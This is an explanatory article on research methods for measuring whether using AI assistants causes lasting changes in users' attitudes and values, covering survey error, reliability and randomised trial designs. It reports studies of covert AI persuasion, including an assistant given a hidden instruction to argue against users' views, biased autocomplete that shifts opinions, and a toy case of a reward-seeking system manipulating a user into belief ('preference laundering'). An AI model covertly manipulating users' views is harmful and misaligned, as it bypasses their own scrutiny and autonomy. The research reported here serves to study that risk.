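# Measuring whether AI use causes lasting changes in users' attitudes and values

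## What counts as a lasting change in an attitude or value

Research on AI and attitude change examines whether using assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude changes people's views, and whether the change remains afterwards. Its methods come from survey research, social psychology and randomised trials. Most of the experimental evidence comes from two designs. In a single-conversation experiment, people have one assigned conversation with a chatbot, usually as part of a survey. In a sustained-use trial, researchers randomly assign people to conditions and have them use an assistant for days, weeks or months. In both designs, the evidence is largely people's answers to the same questions at different times, and those answers can change for many reasons.

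Take one user who rates a basic-income policy 3 out of 5 in January, where 5 is the strongest support, and rates it 4 in June after months with an assistant. At least five explanations fit:

1. The user came to like the policy more, and the assistant caused it.
2. The user came to like the policy more for some other reason, such as losing a job or talking to a persuasive friend.
3. Nothing happened. The user wavers between 3 and 4, and random error produced a 3 on one day and a 4 on the other.
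4. The question came to mean something else to the user, who pictured a replacement for welfare in January and a supplement to it in June. Survey researchers call this response shift.
5. The user's way of answering changed. By June the user avoids the middle of the scale, say, or has guessed what the researchers hope to find.

When users' answers change, a good study mostly works to rule out explanations other than AI use having changed their attitudes. Researchers use a comparison group to account for other causes and repeated measurements to account for random error. They also check whether people have come to interpret the questions differently over time. To account for changes in how people answer, they need to examine the survey itself, including how repeated questioning affects respondents.

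Random error alone can produce a lot of apparent change. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) noted that when the same people answered the same question twice, six months apart, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer, compared with about 30% expected by chance. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, King and Jenke (2026) report that about 25% of people switch answers on questions with two options, a figure they say has held for 75 years. They found that switching barely drops even when respondents have fixed knowledge of their preferences and the questions are of high quality. Among 1,000 users, then, some 250 might switch sides on a yes-or-no question even if AI use had no effect on them.

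### Attitudes, values and preferences

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a particular thing, such as a policy, a group or a technology. This is close to the definition in *Attitudes* (Tormala and Rucker, 2025), a review of the field. *Attitudes* also reports that most psychologists think people can store evaluations in memory and retrieve them, while some think people construct an attitude each time they need one. This dispute probably matters less for a trial than it seems to. If people construct their attitudes, a lasting change is a change in what a person tends to construct, across ordinary days and moods.

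A value is a general and usually stable standard for what matters, such as fairness, security or independence. According to *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023), values, unlike attitudes, apply across situations. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport and at home. People use values to judge policies and other people, and they rank them, so a change in values is a change in priorities. Schwartz calls it hazardous to infer those priorities from opinions on specific matters, because several values may lie behind one opinion. The user who moved from 3 to 4 may have come to care more about equality, or may care about it as much as before but have learned that the policy costs less than expected.

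A preference ranks options, as when someone would rather discuss a personal problem with a friend than with a chatbot. Behaviour can change without the ranking changing. The same person may ask the chatbot at midnight because it is available, and still prefer the friend. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) therefore treats preference change as separate from behaviour change. Preference drift is a gradual change in what users want or value, caused by using an AI system.

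### What an answer contains

A simple equation keeps the rival explanations apart:

observed answer = true score + passing influence + random error + systematic bias

The true score is the part of an answer that reflects the person's underlying position at that time. A passing influence is real but short-lived, such as a headline from that morning or a conversation that ended ten minutes ago. Random error is the part that would change if the person answered again immediately with no memory of the first answer. Systematic bias, such as from a leading question or a habit of agreeing, pushes answers in a consistent direction.

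Alwin (1989), in *Problems in the estimation and interpretation of the reliability of survey data*, divides a survey answer into more parts. Besides the true variable and random error, the equation includes a constant effect of question wording, other stable traits that the question happens to measure, and error that carries over from one occasion to the next, for instance because people remember what they said. It has no separate term for passing influences. A study of lasting change needs one, because answers given straight after a chat will reflect the mood of the chat as well as any change of view.

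A user's answer can change between January and June even if their underlying position does not. If their true score was 3.4 both times, a random error of −0.4 in January would give an answer of 3. In June, a random error of +0.4 and a further 0.2 from a sympathetic news story would give an answer of 4. Subtracting the January answer from the June answer removes any bias that was the same in both months, but not bias that changed because the user read the question differently or changed their way of answering.

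Reliability is the share of the variance in answers that comes from differences in true scores rather than random error. If the variance is 1.0 and true scores account for 0.6 of it, reliability is 0.6. Estimating reliability requires measuring the same people repeatedly. Alwin stresses that a question can be highly reliable without measuring what the researcher had in mind.

There is some evidence on how often changed answers last. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) examined 183 questions from US General Social Survey panels, which questioned the same people three times, about two years apart. Of the 536 resulting sets of answers, 71% best fit a model in which each person has a fixed baseline and departs from it only temporarily. Models with durable updating fit best in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The method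 doesn't show how many individuals changed permanently, and the study covers general social questions, not the effects of any technology. Still, the results suggest that a changed answer should be treated as probably temporary until later answers show otherwise.

### Reading the size of an effect

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform and had people use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these users to conditions for another eight weeks. One group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's earlier position on universal basic income whenever the topic fitted naturally. The others used an unmodified assistant, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

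Random assignment means that chance decides who gets which assistant. With thousands of people, other influences on their answers roughly balance between the groups. If 5% of users lose a job during the trial, for example, about 5% of each group will. The same holds for exposure to news and for random error, so a difference between groups is probably due to the assistant. Random assignment does not establish whether the assistant changed people's views or only how they interpreted the question.

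The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of assignment to a condition, whether or not people complied or encountered what the researchers intended. If 60 of 100 assigned users encounter an argument and each shifts 0.10 points, while the other 40 don't change, the effect is 0.06 points. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, 40% of the group with the persuasive assistant never discussed basic income with it, but the researchers kept them in the main comparison. Dropping them would have left only users who talk about money and work, who may differ from the others in ways that also affect their views on basic income.

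An effect in standard deviations (SD) is a difference measured against the normal spread of answers between people. The hidden instruction moved attitudes by 0.034 SD in the intended direction, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, so one SD was roughly 1.4 points. SD units let us compare questions with different scales, but random error widens the spread and makes effects look smaller. With a reliability of 0.64, the spread of true scores is only 0.8 (the square root of 0.64) of the spread of answers, so a shift of 0.10 SD in true scores shows up as 0.08 SD in answers.

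If a trial were repeated many times, 95% of the 95% confidence intervals calculated from its data would contain the true effect. Each interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. Here the standard error was 0.018 SD, and the interval ran from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD. The result passed the researchers' one-sided test for statistical significance. It is compatible with practically no effect and with one twice the estimate, but it rules out a large effect.

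### The causal quantity

What a study of lasting change wants to know is the difference between a person's position after a period of use and the position the same person would have held without it, measured some time after the exposure. For person i, with the measurement k weeks after the period ends:

effect = (i's true score at week k, having used the assistant) − (i's true score at week k, not having used it)

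Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the exposure. Random assignment instead lets researchers estimate the average effect, using the unexposed group to approximate what the exposed group would have been like without the exposure.

The meaning of "without it" needs spelling out, and it differs a good deal between trials. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, both groups used a chatbot for the full eight weeks, so the comparison isolates the effect of the hidden instruction but does not show the effect of using a chatbot for eight weeks. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days, with or without personalisation. Several perceptions of the AI changed over the week, which they attribute mainly to repeated exposure. But every group talked to a chatbot and filled in a daily survey,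 so the design cannot separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions five times.

A study that takes AI away from users comes closer to showing what they are like without it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one, and blocked access to more than thirty assistants. Loneliness, which is neither an attitude nor a value, fell by 0.10 SD in the fourteen-day group relative to the one-day group. Two weeks after people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 SD. But the fourteen-day group still reported using AI less at that point, so the later difference may reflect their lower current use as well as an after-effect of the break.

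### Three questions that often run together

The evidence so far suggests that chatbots instructed to persuade can change people's minds. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*, about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points in her favour on average. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, the single overt conversation moved attitudes to basic income by 0.36 standard deviations, ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

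Whether ordinary use changes minds is a separate question, because ordinary assistants are not instructed to persuade and users mostly talk about other things. The hidden-persuasion result falls between the two questions because the assistant had an agenda but the setting resembled everyday use, except that participants were paid for at least ten conversations a week. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to everyday use. In this 28-day study, 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day. Their preferences about whom to talk to shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. This is a preference about AI itself, so the result does not show that views on unrelated subjects would also change.

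No particular delay makes a change "lasting", so a claim of persistence should include the number of weeks after which the change was measured. In a side experiment on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with an assistant that presented it favourably. Attitudes moved by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD of that change remained three weeks later. The first measurement alone could not have shown how much would last.

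Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) merge all three questions in the title *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They had 53 people rate the immorality of short scenarios, such as a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance. A chatbot instructed to shift the ratings then discussed some of the scenarios with them. Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for and were still shifted 14 to 16 days later. Because the chatbot was instructed to persuade, the result is weak evidence about ordinary use, and "lasting" means about two weeks. By Schwartz's criteria, a rating of one manager's conduct is an attitude towards a particular act. Showing that fairness itself had gained or lost importance would require evidence across many situations. The chatbot also argued against each person's first rating, and extreme first ratings tend to become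 milder even without persuasion.

### Influence and harm

Researchers worry about preference drift partly because of how developers train AI systems. A system rewarded for satisfying users can give them what they want, or make them want things that are easier to provide. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a toy example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points of reward when it first shows him some. But exposure makes him a believer, and the system then gains 100 points each time it shows him more. Over more than two steps, converting him maximises reward. The example shows what the incentive would favour but is not evidence that deployed assistants do this. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference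 laundering" for the general pattern, in which the system appears to serve the user's wishes while shaping them towards its own objectives.

A change of attitude is not harmful in itself, and a user who moved from 3 to 4 after reading good evidence has, if anything, been helped. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes outcome harms, which come from what the person ends up believing or doing, from process harms, which come from how the person was influenced. Honest argument can still lead someone to a bad decision, while manipulation wrongs a person even if the decision turns out well. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny, whereas manipulation bypasses that scrutiny. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, and the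 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends.

Researchers therefore cannot tell from an effect size alone whether users are worse off, however well a trial estimates it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends that a study specify which changes would count as adverse, and why, along with the possible benefits. Researchers could base this partly on which changes users themselves would accept. People have preferences about how their preferences change, as *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out, and they generally welcome change through their own learning more than change that someone else engineers. Researchers could ask users about this in January, before the assistant can influence their answers.

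## Choosing which attitudes and values to measure

Researchers have to choose their questions before participants start using the assistant, because a question missing from the first wave has no baseline. The candidates are attitudes to specific policies, broad value inventories, moral judgements of short scenarios, the confidence and extremity of people's views, and behaviour. These measures differ considerably in how much random error they contain and in what a change would mean.

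Published studies mostly describe measurement error with two figures. Cronbach's alpha estimates reliability from how closely people's answers to related items agree within one sitting. A retest correlation compares the same people's scores on two occasions. Random error and real change both lower this correlation, so it usually understates how stable people's true scores are.

### What each kind of question can show

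Persuasion studies usually measure attitudes to specific policies. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, for example, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) asked people to rate on a five-point scale whether the government should "ensure a reasonable standard of living for the unemployed". Zaller and Feldman's figures suggest that single questions like this are noisy. A change in attitude means that the person now evaluates the policy differently, perhaps only because they have learned what it costs.

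Value inventories are broader. In Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, people read short descriptions of a person, such as "It is important to her to care for nature", and rate how similar that person is to them. The score for each value is the average of several such ratings. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, internal consistency (alpha) for the 57-item version ranged from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for concern for nature. Schwartz and Cieciuch's *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* tested that version on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of its 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. The 21-item version is quicker but coarser. Vecchione's *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* (2022) gave it to 187 Italians and reported alphas between 0.52 and 0.77 for four broad groups of values.

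People tend to rate nearly all values as important, so a higher rating for one value does not by itself show that their priorities have changed. To measure priorities, researchers can subtract each person's average rating from their rating of each value, or make people choose between values. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, had 2,875 Australians pick the most and least important value from sets of five. Over two years, the values people ranked higher were more stable, so a fall in someone's top value would be more surprising than a change in a lower-ranked one.

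The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers concerns about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For instance, people rate how relevant it is to their moral judgements that "someone showed a lack of respect for authority". A change in their ratings would mean that they give that kind of consideration more or less weight in general. The full version has six items per foundation. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, a study of the Dutch translations, discourages using the 20-item version because four items per foundation are too few. Atari, Haidt and colleagues have since developed a revised questionnaire in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*.

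Researchers can also ask people to judge short scenarios. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas, each about whether someone should cause one death to save five people, and repeated them after six to eight days. The table compares their results with those for values and moral foundations, including figures from the 12-year panel in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*.

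| Measure and interval | Retest correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Four broad groups of values, about 100 days | 0.71 to 0.78 | Vecchione |
| Nine values, one to three years | 0.44 to 0.60 | *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* |
| Nine values, twelve years | 0.38 to 0.48 | *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* |
| Five moral foundations, two earlier studies | 0.68 to 0.82 and 0.46 to 0.75 | Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong |
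| Six moral dilemmas, six to eight days | 0.55 to 0.74 | Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong |

Individual scores change, but averages may barely change even in dramatic times. Vecchione found no average change in any of the four groups of values between July 2020, when Italy had few COVID-19 cases, and the peak of the second wave in November. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans' Endorsement of ...*, surveyed 237 people before and after the pandemic began and found no systematic change in their moral foundations either. Other studies did find shifts. In an Australian panel, for example, security and tradition gained importance early in the pandemic. Still, researchers testing whether a few weeks with an assistant changes average values should probably plan for a very small effect and a large sample.

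### Why a scenario rating does not reveal a value

Nearly half of the ratings that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected changed within about a week, and those that changed moved by almost two points on a seven-point scale. About 14% crossed the midpoint, meaning that the person switched from judging the act right to judging it wrong, or the reverse. Few of these changes look like considered changes of mind. People who had changed a rating by the second wave were more likely than others to change it again by the third, and only about a sixth of the changes came from people who reported having changed their minds after thought or discussion.

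Even without random error, a change in a user's judgment may not reflect a change in values. Suppose a user judges the manager from Teng and colleagues' experiment, who promoted a relative, less harshly than before. The user may care less about fairness or more about family loyalty. But they may instead have the same values and understand the scenario differently, because they accepted an assistant's suggestion that the relative will improve or are picturing a smaller promotion.

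A study should therefore use many scenarios to show a change in how much users value fairness. If fairness matters less to a user, they should also be less harsh in rating exam cheating, unequal pay and other cases that the assistant never discussed, and fairness should score lower relative to other values in a value inventory.

### Confidence, extremity and behaviour

An assistant might make people surer of their views without changing which side they are on. To measure confidence, researchers need a separate question, such as "How sure are you of your answer, from 0 to 100?" They can calculate extremity from the original answers, as the distance from the middle of the scale. If half the users move from 4 to 5 on a five-point scale and the other half move from 2 to 1, the average stays at 3 while extremity doubles.

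Random error can inflate extremity scores. Someone whose true score is 3, the midpoint of the scale, will sometimes answer 2 or 4, and both count as more extreme, so careless answering alone can look like polarisation. Reliability depends on the topic and the scale, so researchers should estimate it in a pilot study.

Researchers can measure behaviour by asking people what they do or by observing them. Vecchione asked how often in the past three months people had done things such as "Obey traffic rules even when breaking them would cause no danger". Such reports depend on memory, and a change may reflect new circumstances, as when someone stops driving. Observation avoids the memory problem, but many observed acts happen only once. For example, a person who has signed a petition cannot sign it again at a later test, so researchers cannot calculate a retest correlation.

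### Why several items are better than one

If a question has a reliability of 0.50 and a variance of 1.0, true scores account for 0.50 of that variance and random error for the other 0.50. Averaging the answers to three equally reliable questions about the same attitude leaves the true-score variance at 0.50, but independent errors partly cancel, so the error variance falls to a third of 0.50, or about 0.17. The reliability of the average is the true-score variance of 0.50 divided by the total variance of 0.67, which is 0.75.

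The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result for any number of items, where k is the number of items and r is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With k = 3 and r = 0.50, this is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Ten items would give 0.91, so each extra item adds less. More items are needed when each is less reliable. At a reliability of 0.25 each, four items give only 0.57 and six give 0.67.

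A true shift of 0.10 SD would appear as about 0.07 SD on the single question and 0.09 SD on the three-item scale. In a simple comparison of two groups after the trial, a trial using the single question would need about 50% more participants than one using the scale to have the same chance of detecting the shift.

The formula assumes that the items measure the same thing and that their errors are independent. Averaging will not remove errors that the items share, such as a bad mood that lowers all three answers or a slant common to all three questions. It can also hide a narrow effect. If an assistant changed only what users believe about the cost of a basic income, answers to one of the three items might change while the others did not, so researchers should report the separate items as well as the average.

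### Topics on which nobody tried to persuade

Most people do not use an assistant to have their opinions challenged. A trial that measures only the topics on which a chatbot argued a case can show the effects of deliberate persuasion, but it will miss any influence from ordinary tasks. Three experiments suggest that such influence is possible, but all three measured opinions in the same session as the AI exposure, and none of the research teams reports questioning participants again later.

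In a study published in *Science Advances* in 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write short essays with deliberately biased autocomplete suggestions. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 participants in all. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. On a five-point scale, the opinions of the autocomplete group ended nearly half a point closer to the AI's side than those of people who wrote unaided. People who read the same arguments as a list shifted less. In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks beforehand and again found a shift towards the AI's side, on topics such as fracking and the death penalty. Warning people about the bias did not reduce the shift.

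The scale makes the result a little harder to interpret. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, 1 meant "no", 3 meant "not sure" and 5 meant "yes". Someone who moved from 3 to 4 may have become surer rather than changed sides, and a separate confidence question could have helped distinguish the two.

AI-written text can shift readers' opinions even when no one has biased it on purpose. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,912 people to read summaries of two events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, written either by Wikipedia or by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants then gave their opinions on related matters, such as whether strikes are appropriate. Those who read GPT-4o's default summaries expressed opinions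 0.14 SD more liberal than those who read Wikipedia's. Summaries with a deliberately liberal framing produced a difference of 0.28 SD, and conservative ones moved opinions 0.13 SD the other way. Because the default summaries were compared only with Wikipedia's, we can't tell which were closer to neutral.

The researchers deliberately chose obscure events. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Karell expects famous events, such as the September 11 attacks, would have produced no effect. A trial should probably include some topics on which most participants have no settled view, because influence may show up there first.

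The older UK study by Haslberger and colleagues comes closest to ordinary work. In July 2023, the researchers gave 1,041 ChatGPT account holders three tasks: improving an email, assessing two opposing texts on basic income, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Afterwards, the ChatGPT group supported government-provided training more, by 0.21 points on a five-point scale, and placed itself 0.33 points further left on a scale from 0 to 10.

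The researchers doubt that anyone's ideology changed. They asked about left and right after the social policy questions, so people who had just supported government help may have wanted to sound consistent. The abstract of the published version, *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), stresses support for training and leaves out the shift to the left. The tasks weren't entirely neutral either, since one dealt with basic income. Most participants were novices using a 2023 chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about people who use today's assistants every day.

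Before a new trial, researchers could ask the assistant their questions to see on which topics its ordinary answers lean one way, then measure attitudes on some of those topics and on some where no lean is apparent. Attitudes to AI itself are also worth measuring, because preferences about whom to confide in are among the few things that have shifted in a trial lasting weeks.

### Attitude effects do not predict behaviour effects

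Researchers often measure attitudes because they are easy to measure, and hope that behaviour follows. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested this in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI instructed to persuade them to sign a real petition, or with one that discussed a neutral topic. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate page. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

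The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. These are correlations between conditions, not people, so individuals who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. They are also imprecise. With only 15 conditions, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.5.

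The pattern behind the correlations is more convincing. Of the eight strategies, giving people facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. In exploratory analyses, attitudes changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. Someone who starts at the top of the support scale can be persuaded to act, but their attitude score can't rise any further.

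Researchers interested in both attitudes and behaviour therefore have to measure both, and should record initial support so that they can separate persuasion from mobilisation. Hackenburg and colleagues measured outcomes immediately after the conversation, and the acts required little effort, so we don't yet know whether months of use would change more demanding behaviour. For a long trial, repeatable acts are more useful than petitions. In the second experiment, participants also decided whether 25 pence should go to the petition's sponsor, another charity or neither. Researchers could offer a similar choice at every wave.

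### Primary outcomes, negative controls and many tests

A study that measures 20 outcomes, with independent tests and no real effects, has a 64% chance of at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5% threshold. Researchers should therefore name one or two primary outcomes in a public plan before they collect data. "Political attitudes" is too vague. The plan should specify the exact items, how to combine them, the groups to compare and the survey wave to use. For example, the outcome could be a three-item basic-income scale measured eight weeks after the trial ends. Other analyses are worth doing if the researchers label them as exploratory. Hackenburg and colleagues first examined the link between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour as an exploratory analysis, then included it in the plan for their second experiment.

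Researchers should also add a few negative controls, which are questions whose answers AI use should not affect. Questions about facts from before the trial work well, such as how often someone went to the cinema in the previous year. If the groups' answers start to differ, the cause is more likely to be dropout or a change in how people answer questions than a change in their views, and the same problem may have distorted the main results. Opinions are riskier as controls because people may discuss almost anything with an assistant over several months. In a short experiment, where researchers know what the AI wrote about, they could use unrelated opinion questions like those Williams-Ceci and colleagues included to disguise the purpose of their study. A control also needs enough items and participants to detect a difference of the same size as the effect researchers hope to find.

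With two primary outcomes, the simplest correction is to test each at 2.5% instead of 5%. For a longer list of tests, researchers can use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results they call significant. Shu and colleagues applied it to their comparisons between types of summary, and Hackenburg and colleagues to their comparisons of each persuasion strategy with the control group. If five outcomes have p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.027, 0.045 and 0.300, their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, in that order. Researchers find the last p-value that is within its limit, here 0.027, and count that result and every one before it as significant. The fourth result, 0.045, would have passed the usual 5% threshold, but it is above its limit of 0.04.

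## Randomising AI use: giving, withholding or altering an assistant

Once researchers have chosen their outcomes, they need groups of people whose AI use differs only by chance. They can randomise who gets an assistant, who gives one up, how the assistant behaves, or who is encouraged to use one. Each design estimates a different effect, so even a good estimate of one effect can't be used as an estimate of another.

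| What researchers randomise | Who takes part | What the comparison estimates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving access | People who do not yet use an assistant | The effect of taking up AI | Effects on established users |
| Withholding access | Regular users | The effect of a break from AI | Changes that remain when people stop |
| Altering the assistant | Users, in every group | The effect of one feature or instruction | The effect of using AI at all |
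| Encouraging use | Anyone who is free to choose | The effect on people who use AI only because of the encouragement | Effects on people who would use it anyway |

### Giving and withholding access

Giving an assistant to a random half of a group of non-users would show how taking up AI affects them, but non-users are getting hard to find. Akbulut and colleagues cite surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults reported using AI daily. The remaining non-users are probably also unusual. They may distrust chatbots, and may react to chatbots' responses differently from people who signed up years ago.

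The comparison group also has to go without an assistant, which is difficult to ensure when anyone can open a free one in a browser. One solution is to test a tool that only the researchers can supply, and to randomise when people get it. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class*, did this with 759 MBA students. Each student could use a voice-based AI discussion partner to prepare for only two of ten classes, chosen at random. The researchers could then compare students who got access early with those who got it later. After two uses, students made about 31% more voluntary contributions in each later class.

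Delayed access makes recruitment easier because everyone eventually gets the tool, but it limits what a study can learn about lasting change. If half the participants wait three months, researchers have an unexposed group only for those three months.

Trials that withhold AI recruit people who already use it. Zhao and colleagues argue that such trials will matter more as non-users become scarcer. They recruited people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked the assistants and checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations to detect use on a phone. The researchers relied on self-reports for other assistants used on phones. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the fourteen-day group and 92% of the one-day group had kept to their assignment.

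The comparison group gave up AI for one day so that both groups had a period without it. The researchers hoped this would make participants less likely to give the answers they thought were expected, and would keep dropout similar between the groups. More of the one-day group still dropped out.

The fourteen-day group became less lonely, had more in-person contact (by 0.18 SD) and felt more social support (by 0.10 SD). The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state, general well-being or time spent working. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the results suggest that even practical use may replace some contact with other people, such as asking a colleague for ideas. Loneliness fell more among people with older accounts, but not more among those who used AI for more minutes a day.

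None of these outcomes is a political attitude or a value, but researchers could easily add a few policy scales and a value inventory to the surveys before the break, at its end and two weeks later. However, the trial would detect only the part of AI's influence that fades when people stop using it. Suppose two years of use have moved users' support for a policy by 0.20 SD, and 0.15 SD of that would remain after two weeks without AI. The trial would find a difference of about 0.05 SD. If the whole change were permanent, the trial would find almost nothing, because both groups would still hold their changed view. A deactivation trial that finds no effect on attitudes could therefore mean either that AI had no influence or that its influence lasted in full.

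Attitudes to AI itself would be especially hard to interpret. People who complied for the full fourteen days received $80, while the one-day group received $5.71. Someone paid to go two weeks without a tool might talk themselves into thinking less of it, regardless of how using it had affected them.

### Encouraging use, and the complier effect

Researchers often cannot make people use an assistant or keep them away from it. In an encouragement design, they instead randomise who is encouraged to use it, for example with a free subscription or a weekly reminder, and let people decide whether to do so. *Causal inference via implied interventions* (2025) describes such designs as common in health and education research. *Design-based nested instrumental variable analysis* (2025) explains that researchers can use random variation in encouragement to estimate a treatment's effect when they cannot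 randomise the treatment directly. The UK study by Haslberger and colleagues was stricter, because it also told the comparison group not to use ChatGPT.

The estimate applies only to some participants. *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (2025) sets out four types of people. Compliers use the assistant if encouraged and otherwise don't. Always-takers use it either way, and never-takers use it in neither case. Defiers do the opposite of what they are asked. The complier effect is the average effect of exposure on the first type:

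complier effect = intention-to-treat effect / (share exposed in the encouraged group − share exposed in the comparison group)

Suppose 70% of the encouraged group use an assistant every week, compared with 45% of the comparison group, and the encouraged group ends up 0.02 SD more favourable to a policy. The difference in weekly use is 25 percentage points, so the complier effect is 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08 SD.

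If there are no defiers, the 45% who use the assistant without encouragement are always-takers, the 30% who don't use it despite encouragement are never-takers, and the remaining 25% are compliers. The encouragement does not change whether always-takers and never-takers use the assistant, so it should not change their attitudes either. The whole average difference of 0.02 SD then has to come from the compliers, whose attitudes must have moved by 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08 SD on average.

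Besides random assignment, this reasoning needs four assumptions:

- The encouragement changes exposure. If it raises use by only 2 percentage points, researchers have to divide by 0.02, which multiplies any chance difference between the groups by 50.
- The encouragement affects attitudes only through the exposure that the researchers measure. This is called the exclusion restriction. A training session that praises AI would violate it if the session changed the attitudes of people who never went on to use the assistant.
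- Nobody is a defier. A reminder could create one by annoying someone so much that they delete the app.
- One person's assignment does not affect another person's answers. If an encouraged participant reads an assistant's answers aloud to a partner in the comparison group, both have had some exposure.

Defining exposure too narrowly can violate the exclusion restriction. In the MBA trial, between 92% and 99% of the students assigned to a session had at least one conversation with the AI, but only 38% to 67% talked to it for ten minutes, which Wang and colleagues define as qualifying use. If the intention-to-treat effect in such a trial were 0.10 SD, dividing by 0.95 for any use would give about 0.11 SD, while dividing by 0.50 for ten minutes of use would give 0.20 SD. The larger estimate is right only if conversations shorter than ten minutes have no effect.

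*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, advises making the intention-to-treat effect the main result and using the complier effect as a check. This seems right. The intention-to-treat effect does not depend on how researchers define exposure. Dividing it by the change in exposure gives the complier effect, but this doesn't make the evidence stronger, since the standard error grows by about the same factor.

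In an encouragement trial run today, people who already rely on an assistant every day are always-takers, so the complier effect excludes them. It describes people who were undecided enough for a reminder or a free subscription to change whether they used an assistant. This is a further problem for studying preference drift, because long use has probably had less chance to change these people than to change daily users.

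### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

Velez and colleagues altered what the assistant did and left everyone free to use it. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They intended the first four weeks on the platform to familiarise participants with the assistant before the persuasion began, and participants who already used another assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences. During those weeks, average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. In the experiment, 1,422 people had the covertly persuasive assistant and 1,738 had an unmodified one. Of those with the unmodified assistant, 632 also had the openly persuasive conversation in the final survey.

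The researchers chose universal basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits into conversations about jobs, money and automation. The hidden instruction limited the assistant to one brief argument per conversation. For users who had been neutral, the researchers randomly chose which side the assistant argued.

The assistant had few openings to bring up basic income. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They therefore added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested conversation topics about money on its home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had had at least one conversation in which the assistant mentioned basic income. Every group got the new features, so the comparison remained fair, but without them the assistant would have reached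 fewer people in the eight weeks. Even with them, it mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

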